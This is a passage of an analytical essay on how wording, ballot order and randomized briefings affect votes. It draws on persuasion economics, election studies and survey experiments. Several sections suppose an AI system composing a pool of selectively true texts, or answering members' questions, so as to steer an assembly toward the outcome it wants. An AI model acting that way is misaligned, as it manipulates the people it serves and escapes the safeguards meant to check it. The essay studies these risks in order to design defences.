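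Part of that link could come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, the link is a reason not to treat unstable answers as noise around everyone else's view. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency. That is a problem for one of Goldin and Reck's remedies, which compares consistent and sensitive people who share the same recorded characteristics. If recorded characteristics don't account for the difference between the two groups, matching on them won't remove it.

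The same data show how averages can hide differences in individual ratings. Two wordings of a question about finding weaknesses in software had almost equal average harm scores, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some raters must therefore have scored the first wording higher and others the second, which frame monotonicity rules out. For two versions of a request about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Pooling the two wordings would average out the differences in the first case, but in the second the result would depend on how often each wording was used.

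Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, but it is too small to be strong evidence. Fifteen people rated two pairs of equivalent requests on a scale from 1 to 100. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points between wordings, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs. Two people (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. This is hard to reconcile with the 17.7-point average, which would require those two to have moved by a huge amount or nearly everyone else to have moved by just under 15 points.

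A better way to learn what sensitive members prefer is to make some of them less sensitive. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something that affects how carefully people choose but not what they want, such as time pressure. Suppose the city gave a random half of a very large assembly an extra afternoon to study, and in that half 54% voted Yes in one arm and 44% in the other. The sensitive share would have fallen from 20% to 10%, and the consistent Yes share would have risen from 36% to 44%. So of every ten people who stopped following their text, eight preferred Yes. If the remaining sensitive people were like them, 52% of the assembly would prefer Yes.

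This works only if the extra afternoon reveals people's preferences without changing them, which is doubtful in a body meant to let people change their minds. It also treats the judgment of people who have thought harder as a guide to everyone else's. Bartels once held a similar idea, that well-informed people's views show what others would want if they knew more. He gave it up because he found that following politics closely sometimes makes people more likely to deny facts they dislike.

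### If the sensitive members are indifferent

Perhaps the 20 follow their text because they have no preference but have to choose an option. Goldin and Reck rule this out by assuming that everyone strictly prefers one option.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the indifference reading to AI systems in *Utility Engineering*, a study of whether language models have consistent preferences. They asked models to choose between two outcomes and presented each pair in both orders. Some models often picked whichever outcome was in a particular position. The researchers treated this as a sign of indifference and averaged over the two orders, so such a pair counted as an even split. With this averaging, the models' choices fitted a single ranking of outcomes better.

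If the 20 housing members whose votes depend on the text are happy with either result, assigning texts by lot does them no harm. Giving everybody text A would do harm, because those 20 would join the 36 who want Yes and outvote the 44 who want No. An "I don't mind" box would solve the problem more directly. With the 20 abstaining, Yes would get 36 of 80 votes, or 45%.

Zaller and Feldman, however, report experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues in which the order of survey questions affected only respondents who had mixed feelings about an issue and also said it was very important to them. Their answers shifted by 19 points on average. The teacher who changed sides on public spending had been emphatic when first asked.

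The city could test for indifference by slightly improving one option. Suppose it promises that, if the proposal fails, every claimant will get a message with the date of their decision. Someone who was indifferent should now vote No whichever text she read. If text A's readers still vote Yes, they were not indifferent, and their votes reflect something the text brought out in them. A language model's choices could be tested the same way, by checking whether a small improvement to one option overrides the effect of position.

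### Treating the spread as a reason not to act

Averaging assumes that the city needs a single number from two conflicting results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, took a different approach in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposing that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Sometimes that question has no stable answer because the extrapolation is unpredictable or random, which Yudkowsky calls spread. An example would be a result that depends on which text someone happened to read. He wants the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and have little spread, and to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

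In the housing vote, this means the proposal needs a majority in both arms. It gets 56% in one and 36% in the other, so the official keeps signing. The pooled result leads to the same outcome. The two rules lead to different outcomes if 55% of the consistent members favor the proposal, because the arms then come out at 64% and 44% and the pooled result is 54%. Averaging would then let the system approve claims alone, while Yudkowsky's approach would still require the official's signature.

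Under Goldin and Reck's four assumptions, the share of members who prefer Yes lies between the results of the two arms. If both results are above half, most members prefer the proposal, regardless of what the framing-sensitive members want. If only one is, the city would be relying on a guess about what those members want.

Not acting also does harm, because claimants keep waiting for their money and people who like the current arrangement win every unclear vote. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI whose mistakes might be impossible to undo, and the case for caution is weaker when a city can run a six-month trial and stop it. The rule also makes the outcome depend heavily on the least favorable text, since low support in a single arm is enough to block a proposal.

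A city that prefers the average still has a reason to publish each arm's result. A pooled 54% could come from arms of 53% and 55%, in which case the wording barely affected support and a majority backed the proposal under both texts. It could also come from arms of 64% and 44%, in which case the pooled majority depends on how many participants were assigned to each text.

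## How the choice of framings can steer a vote under honest randomization

The framing-sensitive members in the housing vote followed their text without weighing it. A writer who wants a Yes can also steer more careful members, who treat a briefing as evidence and allow for the writer's preference. Economists have shown this in work on information design, which studies the choice of what other people learn before they decide. The writer can do it without making false statements or rigging the lot.

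### A prosecutor and a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge who thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty, and who will convict if guilt comes to seem at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows what he has chosen, and the law requires the prosecutor to report whatever he finds.

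Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating report is then right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

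Because the judge reasons correctly, the prosecutor's only constraint is that the judge's beliefs after the report must average out to her starting belief. Here, 60 cases at 0.5 and 40 at 0 average 0.3. Her conviction rate need not equal that belief, because she convicts at 0.5 just as she would at 1. The investigation leaves her no worse off, since she decides 70 cases in 100 correctly with or without it.

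The model assumes that the sender (the prosecutor) commits to the odds in advance and that the receiver (the judge) knows them. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before they enroll patients.

### An honest lot over a loaded pool

Suppose that auditors have checked how often the housing system wrongly refuses claims, but the members have not seen the result. The members put the probability that the record is good enough to do without the official's signature at 0.4, and each will vote Yes if that probability reaches 0.5. The system has the auditors' report, aims for a Yes, and writes a pool of three texts. If the record is good, all three are favorable. If it is bad, two are favorable and the third describes the failures. The favorable texts can be entirely true, because even a bad audit contains some flattering passages. The clerk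 draws one of the three texts for each member, with equal chances, and everybody knows how the system composes the pool.

The record is good with probability 0.4, and a member then always draws a favorable text. The record is bad with probability 0.6, and two of the three texts are then favorable, so the probability that the record is bad and she draws a favorable text is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. Because these two cases are equally likely, a member who draws a favorable text raises her belief that the record is good to exactly 0.5 and votes Yes. A member who draws the third text knows that the record is bad and votes No.

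If the record is good, all 100 members vote Yes. If it is bad, about 67 do, and the chance of fewer than 51 is below one in a thousand, so the proposal almost certainly passes either way. Yet the average belief is 0.5 when the record is good and one third when it is bad. Weighted by how likely each case is, that averages to 0.4, which is where the members started.

| What the members receive | Passes if the record is good | Passes if the record is bad | Assembly decides correctly |
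|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | never | never | 60% |
| One text from the pool, drawn once for everybody | always | two times in three | 60% |
| One text from the pool, drawn separately for each member | always | practically always | 40% |
| The auditors' report | always | never | 100% |

In this example, drawing a text separately for each member causes the harm. When the record is bad, a single draw for the whole assembly would give everyone the third text one time in three, and the proposal would then fail. With separate draws, the third text reaches some members but almost never a majority, so the proposal almost always passes. Each member still votes correctly 60% of the time, the same as without a briefing, but the assembly decides correctly only 40% of the time.

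To win when the record is bad, the writer needs to convince only a little over half the members, so it could use fewer favorable texts and make each one more persuasive. In a large assembly, this would work on members whose starting belief was barely above one third.

The scheme depends on members not seeing the rest of the pool. If the city published all three texts, everybody would notice the unfavorable one and know the record was bad. Conversation helps in the same way, because at a table of ten the chance that nobody holds the third text is under 2%. People who read alone online don't have this protection. Publication would still leave the writer some influence, because the system could make the entire pool favorable in two out of three cases where the record is bad, which has the same effect as drawing one text for everybody.

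### Voters with different interests

When voters want different things, a message that everybody sees can also harm them. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a politician who wants a proposal to pass and designs a public test of it. One of their examples has three voters and three equally likely situations. In each situation, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two lose 1 each, so every voter expects to lose 0.3. Without a test, all three vote No. With full information, the two who would lose vote it down.

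The politician instead designs a test that rules out only one of the situations. The other two are then equally likely. The two voters who could still be the winner each expect to gain 0.05, so they vote Yes and the proposal always passes. The test result is always true, but all three voters are worse off than without the test.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule the politician's test never leaves a majority of voters better off than no test. They assume that voters start with the same beliefs and that the politician has no private information. Requiring more than a simple majority can help, because the politician must then run a more informative test to win. If the voters would have rejected the proposal without a test, a majority of them do at least as well under unanimity as under simple majority. However, a strict rule can also block good proposals, and pooling opposed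 texts makes this worse by pulling every total towards 50%.

In the housing example, requiring unanimity would bring the assembly back to deciding correctly 60% of the time. When the record is bad, the system could then win only if every member drew a favorable text. If it made that happen more than two times in three, favorable texts would be too weak to persuade.

### Voters who ask when their vote matters

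The housing members vote on their own belief alone. Game theorists often assume instead that voters are strategic. A strategic voter knows that her vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split, so she considers only that case. If the record were good, all the others would have a favorable text and vote Yes, so they would not be split. A tie therefore means that the record is bad, and she should vote No even if her own text is favorable. If all the members reason like this, the scheme no longer works.

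In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2019) analyze a general model of strategic voters who choose between two policies by simple majority and differ in how much doubt they will accept. Some always back the same policy, though neither side has enough of these partisans for a majority. Each voter also has a little independent private information. Without a persuader, a large electorate almost surely chooses what it would have chosen if everybody knew the truth. Heese and Lauermann show that neither public messages nor private messages drawn independently for each voter change this.

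Correlated private messages can steer a vote. Suppose a sender nearly always tells every voter the truth, but occasionally sends almost everybody an empty message and tells a few people the opposite of the truth. A voter who hears that the policy is good knows that her vote matters only if the others tie. If everybody had received the same true message, they would nearly all vote the same way, so a tie suggests that her message is false. She therefore votes against the policy. The other voters do the same, and the electorate nearly always chooses the wrong option after receiving accurate information. With other designs of this kind, the sender can bring about any result it likes without knowing the voters' preferences.

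Citizens seem unlikely to read a true briefing and vote against it for this reason. The result describes one equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which nobody gains by changing her own vote, and Heese and Lauermann prove that the same messages also allow an equilibrium in which the electorate chooses correctly. But the mechanism does not need every voter to be strategic. In a calculated example with 199 voters, the sender still nearly always succeeds when 40% of them follow their own beliefs. In another example, the sender gets the policy it wants from 11 voters 93% of the time. Heese and Lauermann do not let voters talk to each other, which members of a small assembly would certainly do.

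A fair coin toss for each member does not rule out this kind of correlation. In Heese and Lauermann's design, a hidden lottery first decides what sort of messages the whole electorate gets, and each voter's message is then drawn independently. An AI system that chooses the pool controls the hidden lottery, while the honest clerk only carries out the later draws. If the city publishes the pool, only public information and independent draws remain, and in their model these do not change the outcome of a large election.

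### When members do not know the odds

Members of a real assembly would not know how the system composes its pool, and whether this helps the system depends on what they assume. A trusting member may take a favorable text as proof of a good record. If most members did so, the system could win every time by writing only favorable texts, however doubtful the members were at the start. A suspicious member assumes that the system would praise the proposal whatever its record, so she ignores the text, keeps her belief of 0.4 and votes No, even when the record is good.

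Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender facing a rational receiver can do no better than commit to known odds. So members' ignorance of the odds gives the writer an extra advantage only over those who are too trusting. Telling members the odds would remove that advantage, but the scheme in the example could still be used, since everybody there knew the odds.

### Rival writers

The city could let the system's opponents write some of the texts. Suppose a tenants' association has also seen the auditors' report and writes a third of the copies, and each copy is signed by its author. If the record is bad, people who read the association's copies learn this and vote No. Two thirds of those who read the system's copies still vote Yes, but they make up only about 44% of the assembly, so the proposal usually fails. If the record is good, everyone who read the system's copies votes Yes, which is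 67% of the assembly, and the proposal passes.

This works because the association can disclose the record itself. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) show in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition does not always produce more information. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that works for a patient with probability 0.2. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company can disclose only whether its own drug works for a patient. Neither discloses, because a company that disclosed alone would lose more undemanding patients than it would gain demanding ones. Each sells to 25% of patients, although both would reach 34% if both disclosed. If each company could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

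Their general condition is that, whatever the other senders do, each sender can produce on its own any more informative result that the senders could produce together. When this holds, competition never gives people less information than collusion would. For the city, this means the association needs access to the auditors' full report, and a contest between two AI companies, each describing only its own system, could leave members poorly informed.

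The model also assumes that everybody sees every message, which is false when each member gets only one text. It further assumes that no sender can bury the others' messages under useless ones, which may not hold when a system can write without limit.

Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, a laboratory experiment that shares its title with the theory, found that a single sender behaved much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict and that two competing senders revealed more in total. Some theories predict the same benefit when senders compete for an audience. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar senders compete for one receiver's business, and each discloses more as their number grows. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the receiver chooses which sender to deal with and gets all the benefit of the information if the senders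 are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences. Assigning readers to writers at random removes this pressure, because a writer gets the same number of readers however little it discloses.

### Requiring a mirror image

A city can also restrict the pool directly by requiring that every text leaning towards Yes be matched by one that leans equally towards No and is equally likely to be drawn. The loaded pools would break this rule, since one has three favorable texts and the other has two favorable and one unfavorable. Under the rule, half the texts are favorable whether the record is good or bad, so drawing a favorable text gives members no information about the record. They still put the chance of a good record at 0.4, and the proposal fails.

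Under this rule, the proposal now fails even when the record is good. The city can avoid this by giving everyone the auditors' report and randomizing only the wording around it.

A looser rule would let the pool depend on the record, as long as it did so equally in both directions. For example, 60% of texts could be favorable when the record is good and 60% unfavorable when it is bad. A favorable text would again raise a member's belief to exactly 0.5. But about 60 members would vote Yes if the record was good and about 40 if it was bad, so the assembly would decide correctly about 98% of the time. If the 60% share were any lower, a favorable text would not persuade any member to vote Yes.

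Mirror images are easy to define for presentation order, since a list of two options has an exact reverse, but harder to define for wording. "Wrong in 3% of cases" has an obvious counterpart in "right in 97%", but the story of a particular claimant who waited nine weeks has no obvious opposite. Whoever judges that two texts are mirror images therefore has some of the freedom that the writer lost under the rule, and can still pair texts of unequal strength or leave the same fact out of both.

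### Replies that the lot does not cover

All these safeguards depend on the messages being fixed before the draw, but an AI adviser that answers questions produces new ones afterwards. The clerk can assign text A or text B by lot. If members then ask the housing system what a missing signature would mean for them, its answers come from outside the pool, and nobody has published them, paired them with mirror images or set their odds.

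In the original housing vote, texts A and B split the 20 framing-sensitive members evenly and the proposal got 46 votes. If the system's answers win over five of the ten sensitive members who read text B, the proposal gets 51 votes and passes. The Yes share is then 56% among readers of text A and 46% among readers of text B, so the gap between the arms shrinks from 20 points to 10. A city that looked only at that gap would conclude that the system's wording mattered less than before.

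To detect this, the city could randomly choose some members to get the same opening texts but question a human official instead of the AI. It could also randomly assign half the members to question a system that argues for the proposal and half to question one that argues against it. That would extend the mirror-image rule to the conversation, but the two systems might not be equally persuasive, and neither would give the same answers twice.

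## Elections that rotate or shuffle candidate order

A list of candidates is easier to vary fairly than a briefing. The names stay the same in every version, any order has an exact reverse, and voters cannot ask a ballot follow-up questions. Some election officials have varied the order of names for decades and report votes by precinct or district, so researchers can estimate how much the order mattered in real elections.

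### How officials set the order

Many places list candidates in the same order on every ballot. The MIT Election Lab describes American rules that give the top places to incumbents, to the major parties, to the party that won the last race for governor, or to whoever filed first. It says states most commonly order candidates by party or by random lottery. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, counted only 14 states that rotated names in statewide primaries. New York and Kentucky rotated them in some places, and the remaining states used one order throughout.

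The simplest remedy is a single random draw. California adopted one in 1975, after its Supreme Court struck down both incumbent-first and alphabetical ballots. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, describe how officials put each letter of the alphabet in an identical capsule, shake the capsules in a container and draw them one by one. They then sort surnames by the resulting alphabet instead of the ordinary one. In most contests smaller than a county, officials make no further changes to the order, according to Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, a working paper from the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project. Every voter in a city election therefore sees the same order.

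For statewide offices, California also rotates the names. The drawn alphabet sets the order in the first of the state's 80 Assembly districts, and each later district moves the previous district's top name to the bottom. With seven candidates, three of them each lead the list in 12 districts and the other four in 11.

Ohio and New York City rotate candidate order by precinct. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) describes how three Ohio counties did this in 1992. Officials listed the precincts in a fixed sequence. The first precinct's ballot listed the candidates alphabetically, and each later precinct used the previous precinct's order with the top name moved to the end. Franklin County had races with two, three and eight candidates, so it needed 24 versions of its ballot, the smallest number divisible by all three.

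Officials can also rotate the order of names from one printed ballot to the next. This balances the orders more evenly than rotating by precinct, but unless someone records which order each ballot had, nobody can tell afterwards whether order affected the vote. The Ohio counties rotated absentee ballots this way but kept no separate totals for each order, so Miller and Krosnick could not use those votes. Koppell and Steen point out that a voting machine could rotate names for each voter and record the order each voter saw.

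The best-known scheme of this last kind is Tasmania's Robson rotation, first used in 1980 and named after Neil Robson, the state politician who proposed it. Tasmanians number candidates in order of preference. Voting is compulsory, and some people who don't care about the result write 1, 2, 3 down the page, which Australians call a donkey vote. If every ballot had the same order, the top candidate in a column would get all those first preferences. Tasmania prints its ballots in several orders, which spreads these votes among the candidates in the column.

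### Ohio and New York City

Miller and Krosnick expected the first name to have an advantage because voters mostly look for reasons to support a candidate, and think less about each later name as they tire. People who know nothing about a race but feel they ought to vote may settle for the first name that seems acceptable. The effect should reverse if voters can only think of reasons to reject candidates, since the first name would then attract the most objections.

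They tested this on 118 races in the 1992 general election. Rotating through a list of precincts is not random, but it produced very similar groups. They compared the groups in Cuyahoga County on census measures such as income and education, and only five of 696 comparisons showed a significant difference. Chance alone could have produced about 35.

Name order had a statistically significant effect on the vote in 57 of the 118 races (48%), compared with about six expected by chance. Nearly 90% of the significant effects favored candidates near the top, and the average gain from being listed first instead of last was between 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points. That average excludes races with no significant effect, so it overstates the gain in a typical race.

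The gain was larger when the ballot did not show party labels and when newspapers had paid little attention to the race. It also varied by county, averaging 3.65 points in Franklin, 1.66 in Hamilton and 1.08 in Cuyahoga across the five contests that all three shared. Miller and Krosnick attribute the variation to education, because voters around Franklin County were less likely to have been to college, but three counties are too few to confirm this. The researchers also expected tired voters to rely more on order towards the end of a long ballot, but the effects there were smaller.

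Four of the 118 races would have had a different winner under one of the possible fixed orders. Miller and Krosnick concluded that name order had probably done little harm to American democracy, but still recommended rotation.

Koppell and Steen thought this too optimistic, because the Ohio data came only from a general election. In a party primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help voters choose. In many districts, the dominant party's primary is also the only competitive election. Koppell and Steen studied the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, which had 79 contests and rotated names across precincts of about 80 voters each. They compared the share of the vote each ballot position received with the share it would receive if order had no effect. In a four-candidate race, first place should receive 25%, because each candidate is listed first equally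 often.

The first ballot position received more than its expected share of the vote in 71 of the 79 contests. The gain was about 2 percentage points in the four statewide races, and the median gain was 3.6 points in the 75 local ones. Most local contests were too small to provide strong evidence individually, and only 17 showed a statistically significant gain, even at a lenient 10% threshold. The contests also overlapped, since the same people voted in several. But across all the local contests, the first position received 47.9% of the votes, compared with an expected 45.4%, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

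In seven contests the advantage of being listed first exceeded the winner's margin. One was a congressional primary that Anthony Weiner won by fewer than 500 votes out of about 45,000. On ballots that listed him first, he beat Melinda Katz by 3,729 votes to 3,110. On ballots that listed Katz first, she beat him by 3,575 to 3,282. If the city had drawn a single order for all ballots and Katz had been listed first, she would probably have gone to Congress instead.

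### Why the California studies disagree

The evidence from California's elections seems to differ. Ho and Imai studied 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002 and compared each candidate's vote share in the districts where they were listed first with their share in the other districts.

| Candidates | Gain from first place, general elections (points) | Gain from first place, primaries (points) |
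|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Greens | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarians | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The figures for primaries are shares of the party's own vote, which for a small party can mean few ballots. In general elections, the major parties had no detectable gain, but the standard errors are about half a point, so an effect of up to about one point could have gone undetected. Small parties gained a few tenths of a point, which is a lot for a party that starts with 1 or 2%. Ho and Imai attribute the pattern to the effort of reading about each candidate, which matters most when voters have little other information.

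These results fit New York's primaries well. They also fit much of Ohio, where several of the larger effects came in races for judge and other offices without party labels. They fit less well with Franklin County, where US Senate candidate Mike DeWine received 3.4 points more when listed first than when listed last. In the other two counties, his gain was indistinguishable from zero.

Jon Krosnick, Joanne Miller and Michael Tichy reported that in 2000 George W. Bush received over 9 points more in the California districts that listed him first than in those that listed him last. Ho and Imai's findings contradict the claim that ballot order caused this gap. The share of registered Republicans, which officials had recorded before the election, followed almost the same pattern across ballot positions. With seven candidates, Bush came first in every seventh district, a group of 11 or 12, and last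 in another group of about that size. The first group happened to contain more Republicans. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions together, his gain fell to about 1 point, which could easily have been chance. By the same comparison, Al Gore did about 3.6 points worse when listed first.

California and Ohio both rotated candidate order systematically, but the Ohio counties had over a thousand precincts each, so the groups of precincts given each order were similar. California had 80 large districts, and a single draw determined the order in all of them. Similarly, if a city gave each neighborhood one version of a briefing and had only a few neighborhoods, an apparent difference between the versions might really be a difference between the neighborhoods.

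Alvarez and colleagues reached the most skeptical conclusion, finding "little systematic evidence" that being listed first helps a candidate. They studied eight statewide races in California's 1998 general election and estimated the effects of being listed first and of being listed last, each compared with a place in the middle. They adjusted for party registration, ideology and some demographic traits, and accounted for one candidate's gain being another's loss. Of the 44 candidates whose results they could estimate, 12 did significantly better when listed first and 18 did significantly worse. Being listed last helped 13 and hurt 20.

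If order had no effect, about two of the 44 candidates should show a significant result for first place by chance, not 30. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that voters' eyes settle on different parts of the ballot in different races. Another explanation is that their method understates the uncertainty. They analyzed the vote by census tract, a small area with a few thousand residents, but the order of names changed only between Assembly districts. Neighboring tracts share many traits that the adjustments may have missed, so they aren't independent tests of the order. Ho and Imai show that standard methods produce margins of error that are too narrow when a state draws once and then rotates. That would make accidental differences between districts look significant, in both directions.

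In both California studies, name order gave major parties no consistent advantage in well-publicized statewide general elections. For small parties, Ho and Imai found modest gains, while Alvarez and colleagues found no pattern. Alvarez and colleagues did not study primaries and accept that the effect may be stronger there, so their working paper is not evidence against the larger effects in primaries.

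Several of these researchers have ties to lawsuits over ballot order. Koppell and Steen's project began as research for Koppell's father, who was suing New York State over the issue. Alvarez and Hasen had advised the city of Compton, California, in a dispute over the order of names in its mayoral election, in which the losing candidate's case rested on the Ohio study. These ties don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to trust findings shared by studies with different ties, such as the advantage of being listed first when voters have no party label to guide them.

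### A fair draw still has a winner

A single random draw for ballot order is fair beforehand because every candidate has the same chance of first place, but afterwards one candidate has the advantage on every ballot. Suppose two candidates would get 51% and 49% if each were listed first on half the ballots, and first place is worth 2.7 points more than second, which is the average of the significant effects that favored the first name in Ohio's two-candidate races. If every ballot uses the same order, the stronger candidate gets about 52.4% if she wins the draw and 49.6% if she loses it. The less popular candidate therefore wins the election half the time, however many people vote.

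Rotation would give the stronger candidate 51% of the vote, because equal bonuses for being listed first cancel out when each candidate is listed first equally often. The draw only makes the bias equally likely to favor either candidate.

Koppell and Steen compare a single draw for ballot order to a state lottery that gives one candidate a cash grant. The court that heard the elder Koppell's case disagreed, ruling that New York could give the top place on a primary ballot to one randomly selected candidate without violating the US Constitution.

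According to the MIT Election Lab's summary of a study by Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant, candidates listed first in California city council and school board elections won office "between four and five percentage points more often" than expected. In roughly one contest in every 20 to 25, the draw for ballot order put someone in office who would otherwise have lost. The advantage was similar for both kinds of office and no smaller when the local election coincided with a statewide one.

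A fixed rule for candidate order can be worse than a random draw because it helps the same side each time. The MIT Election Lab describes a study by Darren Grant of nearly five decades of Wyoming elections, which found that laws listing the previously winning party first added two or more points to its candidate's share of the vote. Miller and Krosnick list several states whose rules helped incumbents or the governor's party, including Massachusetts, which always put the incumbent first.

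When all voters see the same candidate order, researchers also can't measure its effect by comparing voters who saw different orders. Omar Bradley, the mayor of Compton, lost his seat in 2001 by 281 votes and argued that the city clerk had used the wrong random alphabet, which put his opponent first. The trial judge accepted an estimate based on the Ohio data, transferred some votes from the winner to Bradley and declared him re-elected. An appeals court reversed the decision. Alvarez and colleagues calculated that first place would have brought Bradley only 61 to 104 more votes, but they had to base that estimate on a statewide race with party labels because every Compton voter had seen the same order.

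### What rotation leaves unsolved

Like the lot in the housing vote, rotation evens out the effect of order on the total but does not help any voter choose. The Ohio results suggest that party labels and news coverage would make fewer people depend on the order, but it is easier to legislate rotation than to make voters better informed.

Rotation also has practical drawbacks. Miller and Krosnick mention that it requires more versions of the ballot, costs more, and creates more chances to miscount votes, because the same position on the page stands for different candidates in different precincts. Alaska's legislature once ended rotation partly for such reasons. When the state's Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1998, it accepted that a fixed order would save about $64,000 per election cycle on printing and confuse fewer voters. Alaska has since gone back to rotating.

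Voters may also struggle to find the candidate they want. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of California's 2003 recall election, in which 135 people ran to replace Governor Gray Davis. Candidates couldn't tell supporters which ballot number to look for, because it changed from district to district. With only 80 districts to rotate through, 55 of the candidates never came first anywhere. Koppell and Steen add that rotation makes it nearly impossible to provide accurate sample ballots, which some places require by law.

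A weakness of moving the top name to the bottom is that candidates nearly always keep the same neighbors. In 2026 Alaska's Republican senator, Dan Sullivan, sued to remove a challenger named Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. from the ballot because voters might confuse them. A list sorted by surname puts two Sullivans next to each other, and rotation separates them only in the one order where one is first and the other is last. The Alaska Supreme Court let the challenger stay on the primary ballot, and officials distinguished the two by labeling the senator as a registered Republican and the incumbent.

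Officials can also choose a method of rotation that helps their own party, and Miller and Krosnick cite earlier researchers who found that some had done so. To check for this in Ohio, Miller and Krosnick interviewed the county boards and examined their records. The boards had listed precincts by city and by the date each was created, and had followed the same procedure for decades. To prevent manipulation, California law opens the drawing of the alphabet to the public and requires officials to notify the news media and party chairs beforehand. Ho and Imai tested 23 of the drawn alphabets and found no sign of tampering.

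### When voters rank the candidates

Rotation balances how often each candidate is listed first, but that is not enough if voters rank candidates. In a ranked-choice election, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first preferences and transfer each of those ballots to the voter's next choice. They repeat this until someone has a majority. In pattern ranking, of which donkey voting is one form, a voter numbers the candidates by their place on the page instead of by preference.

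Suppose 30 people number the boxes straight down a list of three candidates, and officials rotate the names by moving the top one to the bottom. Ten people see each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so every candidate gets ten first preferences. But if A is eliminated, all ten of A's ballots go to B, since B is second whenever A is first. B now has 20 of these votes and C has 10, only because of the original order of the list.

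Using all six possible orders solves this particular problem. Of the people who see A first, half see B second and half see C second, so A's ten ballots split five and five.

Even a fully random order can affect the result, because some people choose a favorite carefully and then fill in the remaining boxes from top to bottom. For example, suppose that 39 of 100 voters rank C first, 33 rank B first and 28 rank A first, and that 22 of A's supporters prefer B to C. If everyone ranked sincerely, B would win the final count by 55 to 45.

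Now suppose that 20 of A's 28 supporters number the other candidates in the order printed, although 16 of those 20 prefer B. With a random order, about ten of their ballots go to B and ten to C. The other eight supporters rank sincerely, six for B and two for C. B gets 49 votes and C gets 51, so C wins.

The random order favored neither B nor C, but it replaced a real preference for B among A's supporters with an even split, which was enough for C to win. The result depends on what the people who followed the order would have wanted, the same difficulty that sensitive members posed in the housing vote. This difficulty matters more in a ranked election, where a small difference in one round can decide who is eliminated and therefore which ballots transfer next.

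### When the order carries information

Rotation also treats a name's position as meaningless, but Ho and Imai note that in many states major-party candidates come earlier on the ballot. Voters may learn such a pattern and rely on it.

If a ballot lists the Democrat before the Republican in every race with party labels, some voters will assume that the first name in an unlabeled race for judge is also the Democrat. If officials flip the order in that race, these voters choose the other party's candidate by mistake.

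Rotating candidate order does not always cancel out voters' mistakes. Suppose 51 of 100 voters are Democrats and 49 are Republicans, and that ten of the Democrats and five of the Republicans rely on the pattern. When the race for judge follows the pattern, the Democratic candidate gets 51 votes. When it reverses the pattern, she loses ten votes, gains five, and ends up with 46. If officials use each order in half of the precincts, she averages 48.5% and loses, although most voters wanted her party's candidate. Rotation creates this bias because the reversed order loses her five votes on balance, while the order that follows the pattern gains her none.

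Printing the party label next to each name would remove the need to guess, but many places deliberately keep party labels off the ballot for judges. Another option is to rotate whole parties together, so that the order is consistent within each ballot. Miller and Krosnick describe Colorado counties that did this for partisan races. Half the precincts listed the Democratic column first, and the other half listed the Republican column first. Robert Darcy, who studied those elections, found no effect of order.

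## Survey and group-discussion experiments with split framings

Election officials rotate candidates' names on ballots to make results fairer. Pollsters who vary their questions often also want to know how much the changes affect people's answers. Their basic tool is the split-ballot survey, which randomly divides a sample, gives each part a different wording or order, and keeps everything else the same.

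The same data can show both the difference between the arms and the pooled result, but researchers who want only the pooled result may not publish the difference. In *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions*, Price, Nir and Cappella (2005) asked people whether they were Republicans or Democrats and randomized which party came first. Their ideology scale ran from "very conservative" to "very liberal" for some respondents and in reverse for others. They report only the combined answers from both orders.

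Averaging of this kind protects the totals but not decisions about individuals. Price and his colleagues also used these answers to place each participant in a liberal, conservative or politically mixed discussion group. If the order had shifted someone's answer, she could have been placed in the wrong group, even if another person's opposite error balanced hers in the totals. A city that used a survey to balance the membership of an assembly would have the same problem.

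A split ballot can have more than two arms. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, describe a survey by Sniderman and Theriault about whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some respondents received a framing about free speech, some received one about public safety, and others received both. Each framing alone moved opinion in its own direction. People who received both answered much like those who received neither.

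Rival framings may not always cancel out, even when everybody sees both. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* reports experiments with adults and college students on urban growth and on an extremist group's rally. The size of the effects depended heavily on the qualities of the framings, so a strong argument may outweigh a weak one.

### Six minutes of conversation

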